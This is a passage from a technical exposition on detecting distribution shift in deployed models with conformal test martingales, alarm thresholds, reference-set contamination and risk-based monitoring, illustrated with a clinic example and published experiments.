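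On the variable schedule, the clinic has no planned retraining date. It retrains when at least two of the three martingales are at 100 or more (Ville's rule), or when at least two of the three Shiryaev–Roberts statistics are at C or more. Ville's rule covers the early period, when the martingales still have a reasonable share of their starting value, and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule covers the later period.

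Under the fixed schedule, retraining is planned after C observations, and an alarm can only make it happen earlier. This schedule uses the same vote on wealth, but with CUSUM statistics and a threshold f instead of the Shiryaev–Roberts statistics. The clinic chooses f so that a single CUSUM statistic has at most a 1% chance of reaching it within C observations if nothing changes.

The general bounds are too loose for choosing a threshold. To keep the probability of a false alarm within the first million observations to 1%, the inequality P(τ ≤ L) ≤ L/c would require a threshold of 100 million. Simulation gives a much lower one. In 100,000 runs of a million uniform p-values, 969 CUSUM paths reached 350,000 and 820 reached 400,000. The 99.9% confidence interval for the probability of a false alarm is 0.87% to 1.08% at the lower threshold and 0.73% to 0.92% at the higher one. Vovk and colleagues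 suggest 400,000 because the whole interval for that threshold lies below 1%. This threshold applies only to the Simple Jumper with its usual settings, and a clinic with a different bet would have to repeat the simulation.

The vote raises the question of how three 1% caps combine. Let N be the number of martingales that ever reach 100 when nothing has changed. Each does so with probability at most 1%, so E[N] is at most 3%. An alarm requires N to be at least 2, and

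2 · P(N ≥ 2) ≤ E[N] ≤ 3%,

so its probability is at most 1.5%. The argument doesn't require the martingales to be independent, which matters because all three run on the same patients. The figure can't be improved without knowing how they depend on each other. If each of the three possible pairs crossed together with probability 0.5%, and the martingales never crossed otherwise, each would cross with probability 1% and the vote would succeed with probability 1.5%.

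In the worst case, the vote gives a slightly weaker guarantee than a single martingale, but its alarm doesn't depend on one random split of the training data. The CUSUM vote adds at most another 1.5%, so the fixed schedule brings retraining forward unnecessarily with probability at most 3%. On the variable schedule, by the same counting, the probability that two Shiryaev–Roberts statistics have both reached C by patient t is at most 1.5t/C. The simulated mean of 1.125 million is for one statistic, so it isn't exactly the vote's lifespan.

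Each martingale typically loses most of its wealth on its own fold, before the first live patient arrives. Vovk and colleagues note that the clinic could reset the wealth to 1 at that point, because it already knows that the fold's records are exchangeable, but they expect the reset to improve sensitivity only marginally.

### A threshold that rises with time

Neither component of the fixed schedule works well between the early and late periods. After a few thousand patients, the gambler has lost too much for Ville's rule, and a CUSUM threshold of 400,000 is unnecessarily high for so short a stream. Vovk and colleagues borrow the chess term "middlegame" for this period and propose a CUSUM threshold that rises in proportion to time:

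raise an alarm when γₙ ≥ 4n.

The slope again comes from simulation. Of 100,000 paths with no change in the data, 793 crossed this line within a million observations, which gives a 99.9% confidence interval of 0.70% to 0.89% for the probability of a false alarm.

The table shows roughly how much the wealth has to grow after a shift before each rule raises an alarm, if the Simple Jumper has lost money at its typical rate until the shift. At that rate, its wealth after n observations is about 10^(−0.00172n).

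| Observations before the shift | Ville, threshold 100 | CUSUM, threshold 4n | CUSUM, threshold 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 700 | 2,000 | 400,000 |
| 5,000 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| 100,000 | 10¹⁷⁴ | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 500,000 | 10⁸⁶² | 2,000,000 | 400,000 |

Ville's rule is the easiest to satisfy when the shift occurs within about the first 900 observations, the rising threshold when it occurs between then and observation 100,000, and the flat threshold when it occurs later. The delays differ less than you might expect from the table, because wealth grows exponentially after a shift. If wealth grows by 14% per patient, a shift after 5,000 patients leads to an alarm after about 76 more patients with the rising threshold, 99 with the flat one and 187 with Ville's rule.

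This also helps explain why the rules gave such similar delays in the Wine Quality experiment. The shift came after only 1,000 calibration wines, when the wealth had to grow by a factor of about 5,000 to reach Ville's threshold of 100. The CUSUM threshold was 10,000.

A clinic that adds the rising threshold as a third vote raises the cap on false alarms from 3% to 4.5%. Vovk and colleagues mention the simpler option of using the rising threshold alone.

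### Averaging several monitors

If a clinic raises an alarm as soon as any of three martingales reaches 100, the cap on the probability of a false alarm triples to 3%, as in the wine experiment. Averaging the three wealths and raising an alarm when the average reaches 100 keeps the cap at 1% if the clinic computes all three from the same p-values, for example with three different bets. The average is then a test martingale, like the power bets with divided starting money. It is at least 100 when any one of the three martingales reaches 300, so it gives an alarm at least as early as three separate monitors with thresholds of 300, which together have the same 1% cap.

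The ARL behaves in the same way. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) show in *E-detectors* that an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. So if the clinic raises an alarm when the average of three Shiryaev–Roberts statistics reaches c, the ARL is still at least c. If it instead raises an alarm when any one of the three reaches c, the guarantee falls to c/3, because their expected sum grows by 3 per patient.

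The martingales from the three folds don't share their p-values, so the argument for averaging doesn't apply to them. The time at which the average reaches 100 depends on all three sets of p-values. A martingale's expected value can exceed 1 at a time chosen using information beyond its own p-values, as in the example of the nurse who cancels a bet. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, show this with IID zeros and ones, 30% of them ones. They stopped a conformal test martingale the first time the data contained five zeros in a row, an event that can't be identified from its p-values. Over 10,000 runs, the mean wealth at that time was 1.39. They add that the problem arises even when a clinic runs the same monitor several times with new random numbers and averages the results.

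For the three folds, the clinic can still rely on the 3% cap, because the average can't reach 100 unless at least one of the martingales does. It can lower the cap to 1% by raising each martingale's threshold to 300. Choe and Ramdas instead replace each martingale's wealth with a suitably reduced function of its highest value so far, then average the results. This average is valid even if the clinic looks at the raw data, but the reduction loses a logarithmic amount of evidence.

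### What an alarm leaves open

Under Ville's rule at 100, the probability of an alarm is at most 1% if there is no shift. The probability of a shift given an alarm also depends on how common shifts are, so it isn't necessarily 99%. Suppose 1,000 clinics use this rule, the data shift at 20 of them, and all 20 get an alarm. Up to about 10 of the other 980 may get one too, in which case a third of all the alarms are false.

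An alarm under a rule that controls only the ARL is harder to interpret, because the strength of the evidence also depends on how long the monitor has been running. In the simulations with c = 1,000,000, the monitor had raised a false alarm on three quarters of the unchanged streams by 1.561 million observations. An alarm within the first 2,000 observations is much stronger evidence of a shift, because the probability of one without a shift is at most 0.2%.

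The alarm also does not show when the shift happened. Shin and colleagues monitored the points difference in each game of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, with an ARL of at least 1,000 games. The alarm for an improvement came in early 2015, though they attribute much of the improvement to the return of LeBron James in 2014. With CUSUM, a natural estimate of the date is the point where the wealth was lowest, since that gives the largest ratio. In the nine-patient example, this point is after patient 3, but the thermometer changed after patient 5. The guarantee on false alarms does not give a margin of error for this estimate.

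Vovk reads wealth as an amount of evidence and uses a scale from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, on which anything above 100 is decisive. Wealth doesn't measure the size of the shift. In records of 740 absences at a Brazilian courier company, one of his martingales ended at 100.5. After he changed the score, added two employee attributes and used a finer histogram for the bets, it ended at about 3,447 for the same absences. A small shift can also produce enormous wealth if it lasts long enough. Keeping whichever version gave the highest wealth would void the cap on false alarms, just as redrawing the random numbers would, so a clinic should choose one version beforehand.

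## Why can the evidence fade after a shift, and does a fixed reference set help?

Every alarm rule relies on the wealth continuing to grow after a shift. In a standard conformal monitor, this growth slows because each post-shift error joins the reference set and makes the next one look less unusual.

### How contamination weakens the evidence

In the nine-patient example, two earlier errors from the faulty thermometer lowered the p-value for the 0.8 error to about 0.69. If that error had been ranked against only the five errors from before the fault, its p-value would have been about 0.92, and the bet would have multiplied the martingale by 1.42 instead of 1.19.

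In general, suppose N scores arrived before the shift, and consider the mth score after it. The new score exceeds a pre-shift score with probability ½ + Δ, where Δ measures the shift. It exceeds another post-shift score with probability ½, because both come from the same distribution. The reference set contains both kinds, so the average p-value is

½ + Δ × N/(N + m).

The excess over ½ starts near Δ, halves by the time there are as many post-shift scores as pre-shift ones, and keeps shrinking toward zero.

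Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, illustrate this with normally distributed scores. They took 100 reference scores and 300 unchanged live scores, then raised the mean by one standard deviation for the next 2,000 live scores. In their plot, the p-values jump at the shift and then drift back towards 0.5. By the formula, the average p-value is 0.76 just after the shift, 0.63 after 400 shifted scores and 0.54 at the end.

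The fading also limits the total evidence. If the p-values exceed ½ by a small amount e on average, the bet 1 + η(p − 0.5) gains about ηe − η²/24 in log-wealth per patient. The best stake is η = 12e, which gains 6e². If e shrinks as above, these gains add up to about 6Δ²N over an endless stream. With N = 50 and Δ = 0.1, the total is 3, which multiplies the wealth by about 20, so the monitor will usually not reach an alarm level of 100, however many patients follow. With N = 5,000, the total would be 300, so contamination mainly matters for shifts that come early or are small.

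### Why freezing the reference set isn't enough

Ranking every live error against a fixed set of calibration errors can keep the evidence from fading, because a post-shift error looks as unusual long after the shift as it did at first. But the p-values all share that set's bias, so they are no longer independent, and the proof that the wealth is a martingale fails.

With 1,000 reference scores, the average p-value typically differs from ½ by about 0.009 for as long as the monitor runs. A gambler who learns the direction of this bias gains about 0.0005 in log-wealth per patient, so her wealth grows from 1 to 100 in roughly 9,200 patients even though the data have not shifted. Because the average is almost never exactly ½, a false alarm is practically certain eventually.

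Shaer and colleagues ran such a naive monitor on normal scores with no shift. Its false alarm rate exceeded the intended 5% even with large reference sets, and was highest with small ones.

The same problem affects a single threshold on the p-values. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) examines how far a rule's true false alarm rate, given one calibration set, can be from its target. With a 10% target and 100 calibration points, the true rate has a noticeable chance of exceeding 15%. With 1,600 points, it is very unlikely to exceed 12%, but a rule with a 1% target could still easily flag more than 1.5% of ordinary observations.

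### Charging each bet for the estimation error

Shaer and colleagues keep the reference set fixed and reduce the gambler's winnings to account for uncertainty about how well the set represents unchanged data. Let F(x) be the true probability that an unchanged score is at most x, and let F̂(x) be the share of the n reference scores that are at most x. The p-value of a live score X is p̂ = F̂(X). If the clinic knew F, it could use F(X) instead, which is exactly uniform for unchanged continuous scores.

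The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far F̂ can be from F. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the reference set, the two differ by at most

ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

at every x simultaneously. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ln 40 is about 3.69, and ε = √(3.69/2,000), or about 0.043.

In the version without numerical smoothing, which Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, use, the bet is

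b(p̂) = 1 + κ(η(p̂ − ½) − |η|ε), with κ = 1/(½ + ε).

The stake η lies between −1 and 1, and κ scales the payoff so that it stays between 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues compare the term |η|ε to a tax, because the gambler pays it on every bet whatever the outcome. With ε = 0.043 and a stake of 0.5, a p-value of 0.95 multiplies the wealth by about 1.37. The bet breaks even at a p-value of 0.543 instead of 0.5, and if the p-values average exactly ½, the tax costs about 4% of the wealth per patient.

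To see that the wealth is a supermartingale, suppose the reference set is one for which the band holds. If nothing has changed, the average of F(X) is ½, so

E[p̂ − ½] = E[F̂(X) − F(X)].

Both sides lie between −ε and ε because the band holds at every x, so the expected gain η·E[p̂ − ½] is at most |η|ε. This equals the charge, so the expected payoff is at most 1. Live scores are independent of one another given the reference set, so this bound holds whatever happened earlier. Ville's inequality then caps the probability of a false alarm at α when the alarm level is 1/α.

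With the conditional monitor, both the gambler and whoever decides when to stop may look at the scores themselves, because the bets need to be fair only under distributions close to the one seen in the reference set. A conformal monitor with a growing reference set has to hide the scores, because its bets must be fair under every possible distribution.

The cap depends on the band, which fails for a share δ of reference sets. In those cases the false alarm probability could be as high as 1, so overall it is at most

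(1 − δ)α + δ = α + (1 − α)δ.

With an alarm level of 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 5.95%. A clinic that wants an overall cap of 1% could set the level to 200 and δ to 0.005. This gives just under 1% but widens ε from 0.043 to 0.055.

The charge prevents the monitor from reliably detecting small shifts. With a constant stake, the wealth can grow steadily only if the average of p̂ after the shift differs from ½ by more than ε. For normally distributed scores and δ = 0.05, the mean must move by more than about 0.15 standard deviations with 1,000 reference scores, or about half a standard deviation with 100. If the shift exceeds this limit, the evidence doesn't fade, and Shaer and colleagues prove that the monitor eventually raises an alarm with probability 1. If the shift is present from the first live score and the average of p̂ differs from ½ by g more than the average charge, the expected delay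 is at most of order (1/g²) ln(1/(αg)).

They compared this conditional conformal test martingale (conditional CTM) with an ordinary one that learns its stake by the same rule, the online Newton step. Both monitors set stakes below 0.1 to zero to limit losses while nothing has changed. With 1,000 normal reference scores, the conditional version detected immediate, delayed and gradual shifts faster. They also used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise and blur, and scored each image by the uncertainty of a classifier's prediction. The conditional version was faster on these images once it had about 500 reference images, but with 100 the band was too wide.

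Liu and colleagues later repeated these benchmarks with longer quiet periods before the shift. They found that the conditional version is also slow to detect a shift that comes late.

The proof fails when scores are tied. Suppose a classifier is wrong half the time and its score is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Then p̂ is about 0.5 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so it averages 0.75 even with no shift. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) ran the released code on such data with 1,000 reference scores, and it raised a false alarm within 200 observations in all 5,000 runs. A clinic that monitors whether diagnoses are right would first have to break the ties at random.

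### Betting against the exact probabilities

Instead of guarding against the dependence between the ranks, the clinic can calculate it. Let the rank of a live score be 1 plus the number of reference scores below it, so that it runs from 1 to n + 1. If nothing has changed, the probability that the tth live score has rank j, given all earlier ranks, is

P(next rank = j) = (1 + earlier count of j)/(n + t).

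If there are no ties, the n reference scores and t − 1 earlier live scores divide the number line into n + t gaps, and the tth live score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Rank j covers the stretch between two neighbouring reference scores, or the stretch below the lowest or above the highest. If k earlier live scores landed in that stretch, they divided it into k + 1 gaps, so the next score lands there with probability (k + 1)/(n + t).

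With four reference errors, the first live error has the top rank, 5, with probability 1/5. If it does, the probability that the second also has the top rank rises to 1/3, because a first error above all four reference errors suggests that the reference errors are relatively small.

The table shows the winnings of a gambler who bets everything on the top rank for each of five patients and wins every time. The last column shows how much she would have if the clinic wrongly treated the ranks as independent and paid 5 for every win.

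| Live patient | Probability of the top rank, given that all earlier patients had it | Correct wealth | Wealth if ranks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 35 | 125 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 70 | 625 |
| 5 | 5/9 | 126 | 3,125 |

If nothing has changed, the probability of five top ranks in a row is 1 in 126. The naive calculation gives a probability 25 times smaller.

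*Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2023) had already proved this law for exchangeable scores without ties and identified it as a Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The paper also showed that a small reference set can mislead. With one reference score and 100 live ones, the number of live scores above the reference is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. A clinic whose model makes larger errors on 90 of 100 live patients than on its only reference patient has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the data have shifted.

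Kuang and Xia used the law to build a monitor, the predictive rank martingale. Before each patient, the gambler assigns a probability to every rank, using only the earlier ranks. Her wealth is multiplied by the probability she gave the observed rank, divided by its probability under the law. Under the law, the average multiplier is the sum of her probabilities, which is 1, so her wealth is a test martingale. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most α for any size of reference set. Breaking ties at random extends this guarantee to tied scores. In the test with right and wrong answers, the monitor's false alarm rate was 3.4%, within the 5% limit.

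### Order and dispersion

Kuang and Xia bet on a feature of the rank, because assigning a probability to each of 1,001 ranks would be awkward. They rescale the rank to a position u between 0 and 1, apply a function h fixed in advance, and subtract the expected value of h(u) under the law. The result, Z, averages zero if nothing has changed. The bet is 1 + λZ, and the online Newton step adjusts the stake λ.

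The order feature, h(u) = u − ½, detects when scores have become generally higher or lower. It misses a symmetric change in spread, as in the signed errors of the erratic thermometer, because the average position stays at ½. The conditional CTM also misses this change because it too bets on whether the average position has moved.

The dispersion feature is h(u) = |2u − 1| − ½. It is positive in the top and bottom quarters of the ranking and negative in the middle half, so unusually high and low errors both count as evidence of a wider spread. If the errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation grows by half while their mean stays the same, the order feature still averages zero, but the dispersion feature's average rises to about 0.13.

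A gambler who doesn't know which change to expect can put half her money on each feature. This portfolio is still a test martingale, because both bets use the same ranks, and its wealth is always at least half that of the better bet. In three simulations with symmetric changes, including the one above, the dispersion bet and the portfolio almost always raised an alarm within 1,000 observations, while the order bet, the conditional CTM and the ordinary CTM almost never did.

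### What the speed comparisons measure

Kuang and Xia also reran the conditional CTM's normal-score experiments and added images from CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small corrupted photographs. The table shows how many observations it took for 80% of runs to raise an alarm at a level of 20. The normal-score experiments used 1,000 reference scores.

| Setting | Order bet | Portfolio | Conditional CTM | Ordinary CTM |
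|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate shift of 1 standard deviation | 24 | 27 | 30 | 37 |
| Immediate shift of 2 standard deviations | 11 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| Shift of 2 standard deviations after about 4,000 observations | 113 | 111 | 147 | 167 |
| Corrupted images, 20 reference images | 28 | 40 | over 5,000 | 176 |
| Corrupted images, 30 reference images | 23 | 28 | 3,757 | 61 |
| Corrupted images, 50 reference images | 20 | 26 | 94 | 40 |

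The permitted stakes explain the difference in the first three rows better than contamination does. Contamination can't explain much of it, because 19 shifted scores make up less than 2% of the ordinary monitor's reference set. As Kuang and Xia describe the settings, one observation can multiply the ordinary monitor's wealth by at most 1.25, the conditional CTM's by about 1.43, and the order bet's by about 1.5. Reaching a wealth of 20 then takes at least 14, 9 and 8 winning bets. The observed delays for the larger immediate shift, 19, 13 and 11, follow the same order. An ordinary CTM with higher stakes might close much of the gap.

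With 20 to 50 reference images, the width of the band matters far more. At 20 images ε is about 0.30, and the average p-value can differ from ½ by at most 0.5, so the deduction for the band removes most of the evidence. The order bet requires no such deduction.

But the predictive rank martingale doesn't stop the evidence from fading. When many post-shift errors have had high ranks, the law predicts further high ranks, and another one pays less. In the example with four reference errors, Z is 0.5 for the first top rank, 0.42 for the second and 0.36 for the third. For a shift that begins with the first live score, Kuang and Xia show that the average of Z is close to

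Δ × (n + 1)/(n + t),

which is almost the same as the excess of the average p-value in the ordinary monitor. Freezing the reference set keeps post-shift errors out of it, but they enter the calculation again through the counts. Only the conditional CTM has a signal that stays constant, and it pays for this with a permanent charge.

### Averaged and conditional guarantees

The two methods also have different guarantees. The predictive rank martingale's guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over all the reference sets the clinic might have drawn. The conditional CTM's cap holds for the particular reference set the clinic has, unless that set is among the fraction δ of possible sets for which the cap may fail.

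Suppose 1,000 clinics each draw their own reference set and no shift occurs. If they all use a predictive rank martingale with an alarm level of 100, the expected number of false alarms is at most 10. These could be concentrated among clinics with unrepresentative reference sets, whose chance of a false alarm may be far above 1%. With conditional CTMs at the same level and δ = 0.05, about 950 clinics or more would each have a risk of at most 1%. The others would have no guarantee, so the expected total could be as high as 59.5.

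That figure is a worst case, and in Kuang and Xia's simulations with 20,000 unchanged normal scores, both methods' false alarm rates stayed below the intended 5%. But the overall risk can exceed α even with continuous scores. For five reference scores, δ = 0.9 and α = 1%, they calculate a false alarm probability of at least 1.22%. Nobody would choose such a band in practice, because δ = 0.9 allows it to fail up to 90% of the time.

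A strict enough marginal guarantee implies a conditional one. If the average risk over all reference sets is at most 0.05%, no more than 5% of them can have a risk above 1%. A predictive rank martingale with an alarm level of 2,000 therefore gives the same conditional guarantee as the conditional CTM in the example, with a much lower average risk. The higher level delays the alarm because the wealth has to grow by another factor of 20.

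No useful monitor can keep the false alarm probability at or below α for every reference set and every distribution. Kuang and Xia prove this with an argument like the earlier one about the gambler who saw the raw data. For any reference set and any post-shift distribution Q, there is a distribution that nearly always draws from Q but, with a tiny probability, repeats one of the reference values. This distribution could have produced the reference set, however improbably, in which case live data drawn from it have not shifted. The monitor must therefore raise an alarm with probability at most α on these data, even though they are almost indistinguishable from data drawn from Q. As the tiny probability goes to zero, the same limit applies when the data really have shifted to Q. The conditional CTM avoids this result by dropping the guarantee for a share δ of reference sets, and the predictive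 rank martingale avoids it by guaranteeing the limit only on average over all reference sets.

### A ceiling on detection

Even a marginal guarantee limits what a monitor can detect. Suppose one clinic's reference scores come from a distribution P and its live scores from a different distribution Q, while at a second clinic both come from Q. Nothing has changed at the second clinic, so the monitor may raise an alarm there with probability at most α. Because the live streams behave identically, the monitor can distinguish the two clinics only by their n reference scores. An endless live stream may reveal Q perfectly, but it adds no information about P.

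Kuang and Xia conclude that no distribution-free monitor, whatever its bets, can detect the shift with a higher probability than the best test that uses the reference scores alone, knows both P and Q, and has a false alarm probability of α. For normal scores whose mean moves by μ standard deviations, the ceiling is

Φ(√n |μ| − z),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is the value it exceeds with probability α, about 2.33 for α = 1%. The table gives the ceiling for that cap.

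| Reference scores | Shift of 0.1 standard deviations | Shift of 0.25 | Shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 11% | 46% |
| 100 | 9% | 57% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 20 reference scores and a false alarm cap of 1%, more than half of all half-standard-deviation shifts present from the start would never be detected. This ceiling on detection doesn't contradict the conditional CTM's guarantee of eventual detection, because the guarantee covers only reference sets for which the shift exceeds the charge, and a small reference set may fail this condition by chance. The conditional CTM also has a higher ceiling, because its overall false alarm cap is α + (1 − α)δ instead of α. With α = 1% and δ = 0.05, the cap is 5.95%, which raises the ceiling in this example from 46% to about 75%.

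The limit is less severe if the shift comes later. By the same argument, live scores from before the shift add information about P, so a clinic with 100 reference scores and 900 patients before the shift has the same limit as one that started with 1,000 reference scores. The ordinary CTM can use those 900 patients' scores because they join its reference set, and the predictive rank martingale can use them through its counts. The conditional CTM still estimates P from only the original 100 scores.

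## Does an alarm mean that the model has become worse?

An alarm from a conformal test martingale is evidence that the data have changed. To find out whether its model now makes more mistakes than it did at calibration, and whether the increase is large enough to matter, the clinic needs to test a different null hypothesis.

Suppose the clinic assigns each patient a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. The model's risk is its expected loss, which in this case is its error rate. Let R₀ be the risk on the source distribution, from which the calibration records came, and R the risk on live patients. The clinic also chooses a tolerance ε, the largest increase in risk it is willing to accept. The two null hypotheses are:

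- Exchangeability: the calibration and live records are exchangeable.
- Tolerable risk: R ≤ R₀ + ε.

Exchangeable records all have the same risk, so a rise in risk breaks exchangeability if the sequence starts with the calibration records. But exchangeability can also fail while the risk stays the same or falls.

### A harmless shift and a harmful one

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which a harmless shift set off an alarm. They trained a neural network on a US survey of medical expenditure and gave each prediction an interval designed to contain the true value 90% of the time. After the first 500 of 3,000 test records, they changed the mix of people but not the relation between a person's record and the outcome. The intervals then contained the true value more often than before, so the shift was, if anything, beneficial. The conformal test martingale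 still raised alarms under both Ville's rule and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule.

A harmful shift can also go undetected. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) simulates a label shift with two overlapping classes of points. The classifier is optimal when a quarter of the points belong to class 1. It misclassifies about 33% of class 1 points and 6% of the others, for an error rate of about 13%. If the share of class 1 rises to three quarters, the error rate doubles to 26%.

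Conformal test martingales were run 50 times in each of several settings. The score was based on the probability the classifier gave to labels it ranked above the true one, so it reflected the classifier's mistakes. When the shift was present from the first observation, the martingales didn't grow, as expected, because the stream didn't change partway through.

Podkopaev and Ramdas then gave the martingales a warm start of 100 unshifted points. More of the 50 martingales grew, but only a small fraction detected the shift. The paper plots the paths but gives no exact count.

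Contamination helps explain this result. With 100 scores from before the shift, a straight-line bet could multiply the wealth by only about 15 in total. This figure is a rough guide because the experiment used power bets. With 1,000 earlier scores, the available log-wealth would have been ten times as large. The experiment therefore shows a weakness against early shifts more than a general inability to detect harm.

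A longer warm start is less likely to solve the problem in two further settings. In one, the share of class 1 rose from 10% to 45%, in steps of 5 percentage points every 75 observations. In the other, it rose from 50% to 85% at the same pace. The error rate rose by about nine points in both streams, but it averaged about 13% in the first, the same as on the source distribution, and about 24% in the second. The martingales behaved similarly in both because they measure change within the stream and have no benchmark for acceptable performance. The only drift they detected consistently was much sharper, from 10% to 90% in steps of 20 points every 150 observations.

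### Can a better score solve the problem?

A defender of conformal monitoring can reply that the clinic chooses the score and the bet. If the score is the loss and the gambler bets only on large losses, her wealth falls when the model improves. Prinster and colleagues used bets that could profit from movement in either direction, and that choice partly caused their false alarm about a beneficial shift.

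One-directional bets don't fully remove the difficulty. Suppose the error rate falls from 13% to 9% for a few months and then returns to 13%. By then the reference set includes the good months, so the return to normal looks like a deterioration. Ranking against a fixed reference set, with one of the corrections described earlier, would avoid this.

An alarm also doesn't measure how much worse the model has become. With 50,000 records before the shift, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 11% can multiply the wealth by more than 1,000. A clinic that tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points cannot build that limit into an exchangeability test. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise the same objection. Their score reflected declining performance, but they found it hard to include an interpretable limit, such as a given drop in accuracy.

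### Testing the risk itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose comparing two confidence bounds instead. The first is an upper bound U₀ on the risk at calibration, computed once from labelled records that the developers didn't use for training. It satisfies

P(R₀ > U₀) ≤ δ₀.

The second is a lower bound Lₜ on the live risk, which the monitor updates after every patient. It must hold at all times simultaneously:

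P(Lₜ > R for some t) ≤ δ₁.

The monitor raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U₀ + ε.

If the risk is tolerable and both bounds hold, then Lₜ ≤ R ≤ R₀ + ε ≤ U₀ + ε, so the alarm condition can't be met. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to fail, and the probability of ever raising one is at most δ₀ + δ₁.

The time-uniform bound comes from Ville's inequality. Let Zᵢ be the loss for live patient i and rᵢ its expected value. For any fixed λ > 0, a lemma of Wassily Hoeffding implies that

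exp(λ × [(Z₁ − r₁) + … + (Zₜ − rₜ)] − tλ²/8)

is a test supermartingale when the losses are independent and lie between 0 and 1. It ever reaches 1/δ₁ with probability at most δ₁. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives a lower bound on the average risk so far:

Lₜ = (average loss so far) − ln(1/δ₁)/(λt) − λ/8.

Suppose the clinic's model made 100 errors on 1,000 calibration patients. The clinic wants a false alarm probability of at most 1%, so it sets δ₀ and δ₁ to 0.005 each. Hoeffding's inequality gives U₀ = 0.10 + √(ln 200/2,000), or about 0.151. With a tolerance of 0.05, the alarm line is at 0.201.

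Now suppose 30% of live diagnoses are wrong from the start and λ = 0.4. After 100 patients, the lower bound is only 0.118. It crosses the alarm line after about 273 patients.

An error rate of 18% also exceeds the tolerated 15%, but this monitor would probably never detect it, because it lies below the alarm line. Uncertainty about the calibration risk creates the gap between the tolerated rate and the alarm line. With 10,000 calibration patients, the margin would shrink from 0.051 to 0.016. Podkopaev and Ramdas use sharper bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses. In their simulation, 1,000 source points gave a margin of about 0.025.

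The method makes no assumption about the type of shift and can handle a shift that is present from the first live patient. If the risk changes over time, the null hypothesis is that the running risk, which is the average risk over all live patients so far, never exceeds R₀ + ε.

This average can hide a late deterioration. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 5,000 live patients and then jumps to 30%. The running risk doesn't exceed 15% until about 1,670 more patients have arrived, so the null hypothesis remains true until then. The clinic can instead start a new test with every patient and raise an alarm when any of these tests does. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that this guarantees an average run length of at least 1/δ, where δ is the false alarm probability of a single test, but no longer caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

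An average over patients can hide other harm too. If the model gets better for adults and worse for children by the same total amount, its overall risk doesn't change. To detect this, the clinic would need to test the risk for children separately.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their monitor on a network trained on clean handwritten digits. They fed it digits with several kinds of image corruption, in batches of 50, and tolerated an increase of up to 10 percentage points in its error rate. Over 50 runs per setting, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful. This corruption probably looks the least damaging to a person, so how damaging a change looked was a poor guide to its effect on the network.

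A second experiment added fog to small photographs. The classifier produced sets of possible labels, designed to miss the true label at most 10% of the time, and the tolerated increase was 5 percentage points. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog led to consistent alarms. Fog did less harm when the classifier's settings produced larger sets.

### Which test is faster?

Prinster and colleagues compared the two approaches on harmful concept shifts in three datasets. The risk test monitored how often the true value fell outside the model's prediction interval, with a tolerance of zero. The table gives the mean delay, in observations, over 200 runs. The first two columns of delays are for monitors with a false alarm probability of at most 1%, and the last two for monitors with an average run length of 20,000.

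| Dataset | Conformal, PFA | Risk test, PFA | Conformal, ARL | Risk test, ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 115 | 475 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 192 | 608 | 157 | 157 |
| Superconductors | 170 | 813 | 142 | 188 |

With a cap on the false alarm probability, the conformal martingales were more than three times as fast as the risk tests. Much of this advantage disappears when the monitors control the average run length instead, and on the bike data all of it does. The advantage probably comes from dilution of the running risk, since a risk test that starts afresh with every observation avoids this dilution. On a long stream, however, such a test needs far more computation than the conformal monitor, because its total computing time grows with the square of the number of observations rather than linearly.

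The loss in this comparison also omits the size of the error, which a conformal score can reflect, and records only whether the true value fell outside the interval. Every shift in the comparison was harmful, so the risk test's ability to ignore harmless shifts gave it no advantage. A clinic that expects many harmless changes may accept a slower alarm to have fewer unnecessary investigations.

### When labels are scarce

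Both kinds of monitor need outcomes to track the model's errors, and outcomes often arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of loan default, which a lender may observe only months after its decision. Companies therefore often monitor the inputs instead, although changes in inputs are only weakly correlated with losses in performance. A failed database operation that empties a group of columns may barely affect a model's performance, while a short delay in updating another input may seriously harm it.

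If the clinic can afford laboratory tests for some patients, it can combine them with predictions for the others. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, do this with a second model that supplies synthetic labels, which are guesses at the missing outcomes. In its simplest form, their estimate of the risk is

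(average loss on unlabelled patients, using synthetic labels) + (average true loss on labelled patients) − (average loss on the same labelled patients, using synthetic labels).

Suppose the error rate, according to the synthetic labels, is 18% among untested patients and 11% among tested patients. Laboratory results show that the rate among tested patients is really 14%, so the synthetic labels understate it by three points. Adding those points to 18% gives a corrected estimate of 21%.

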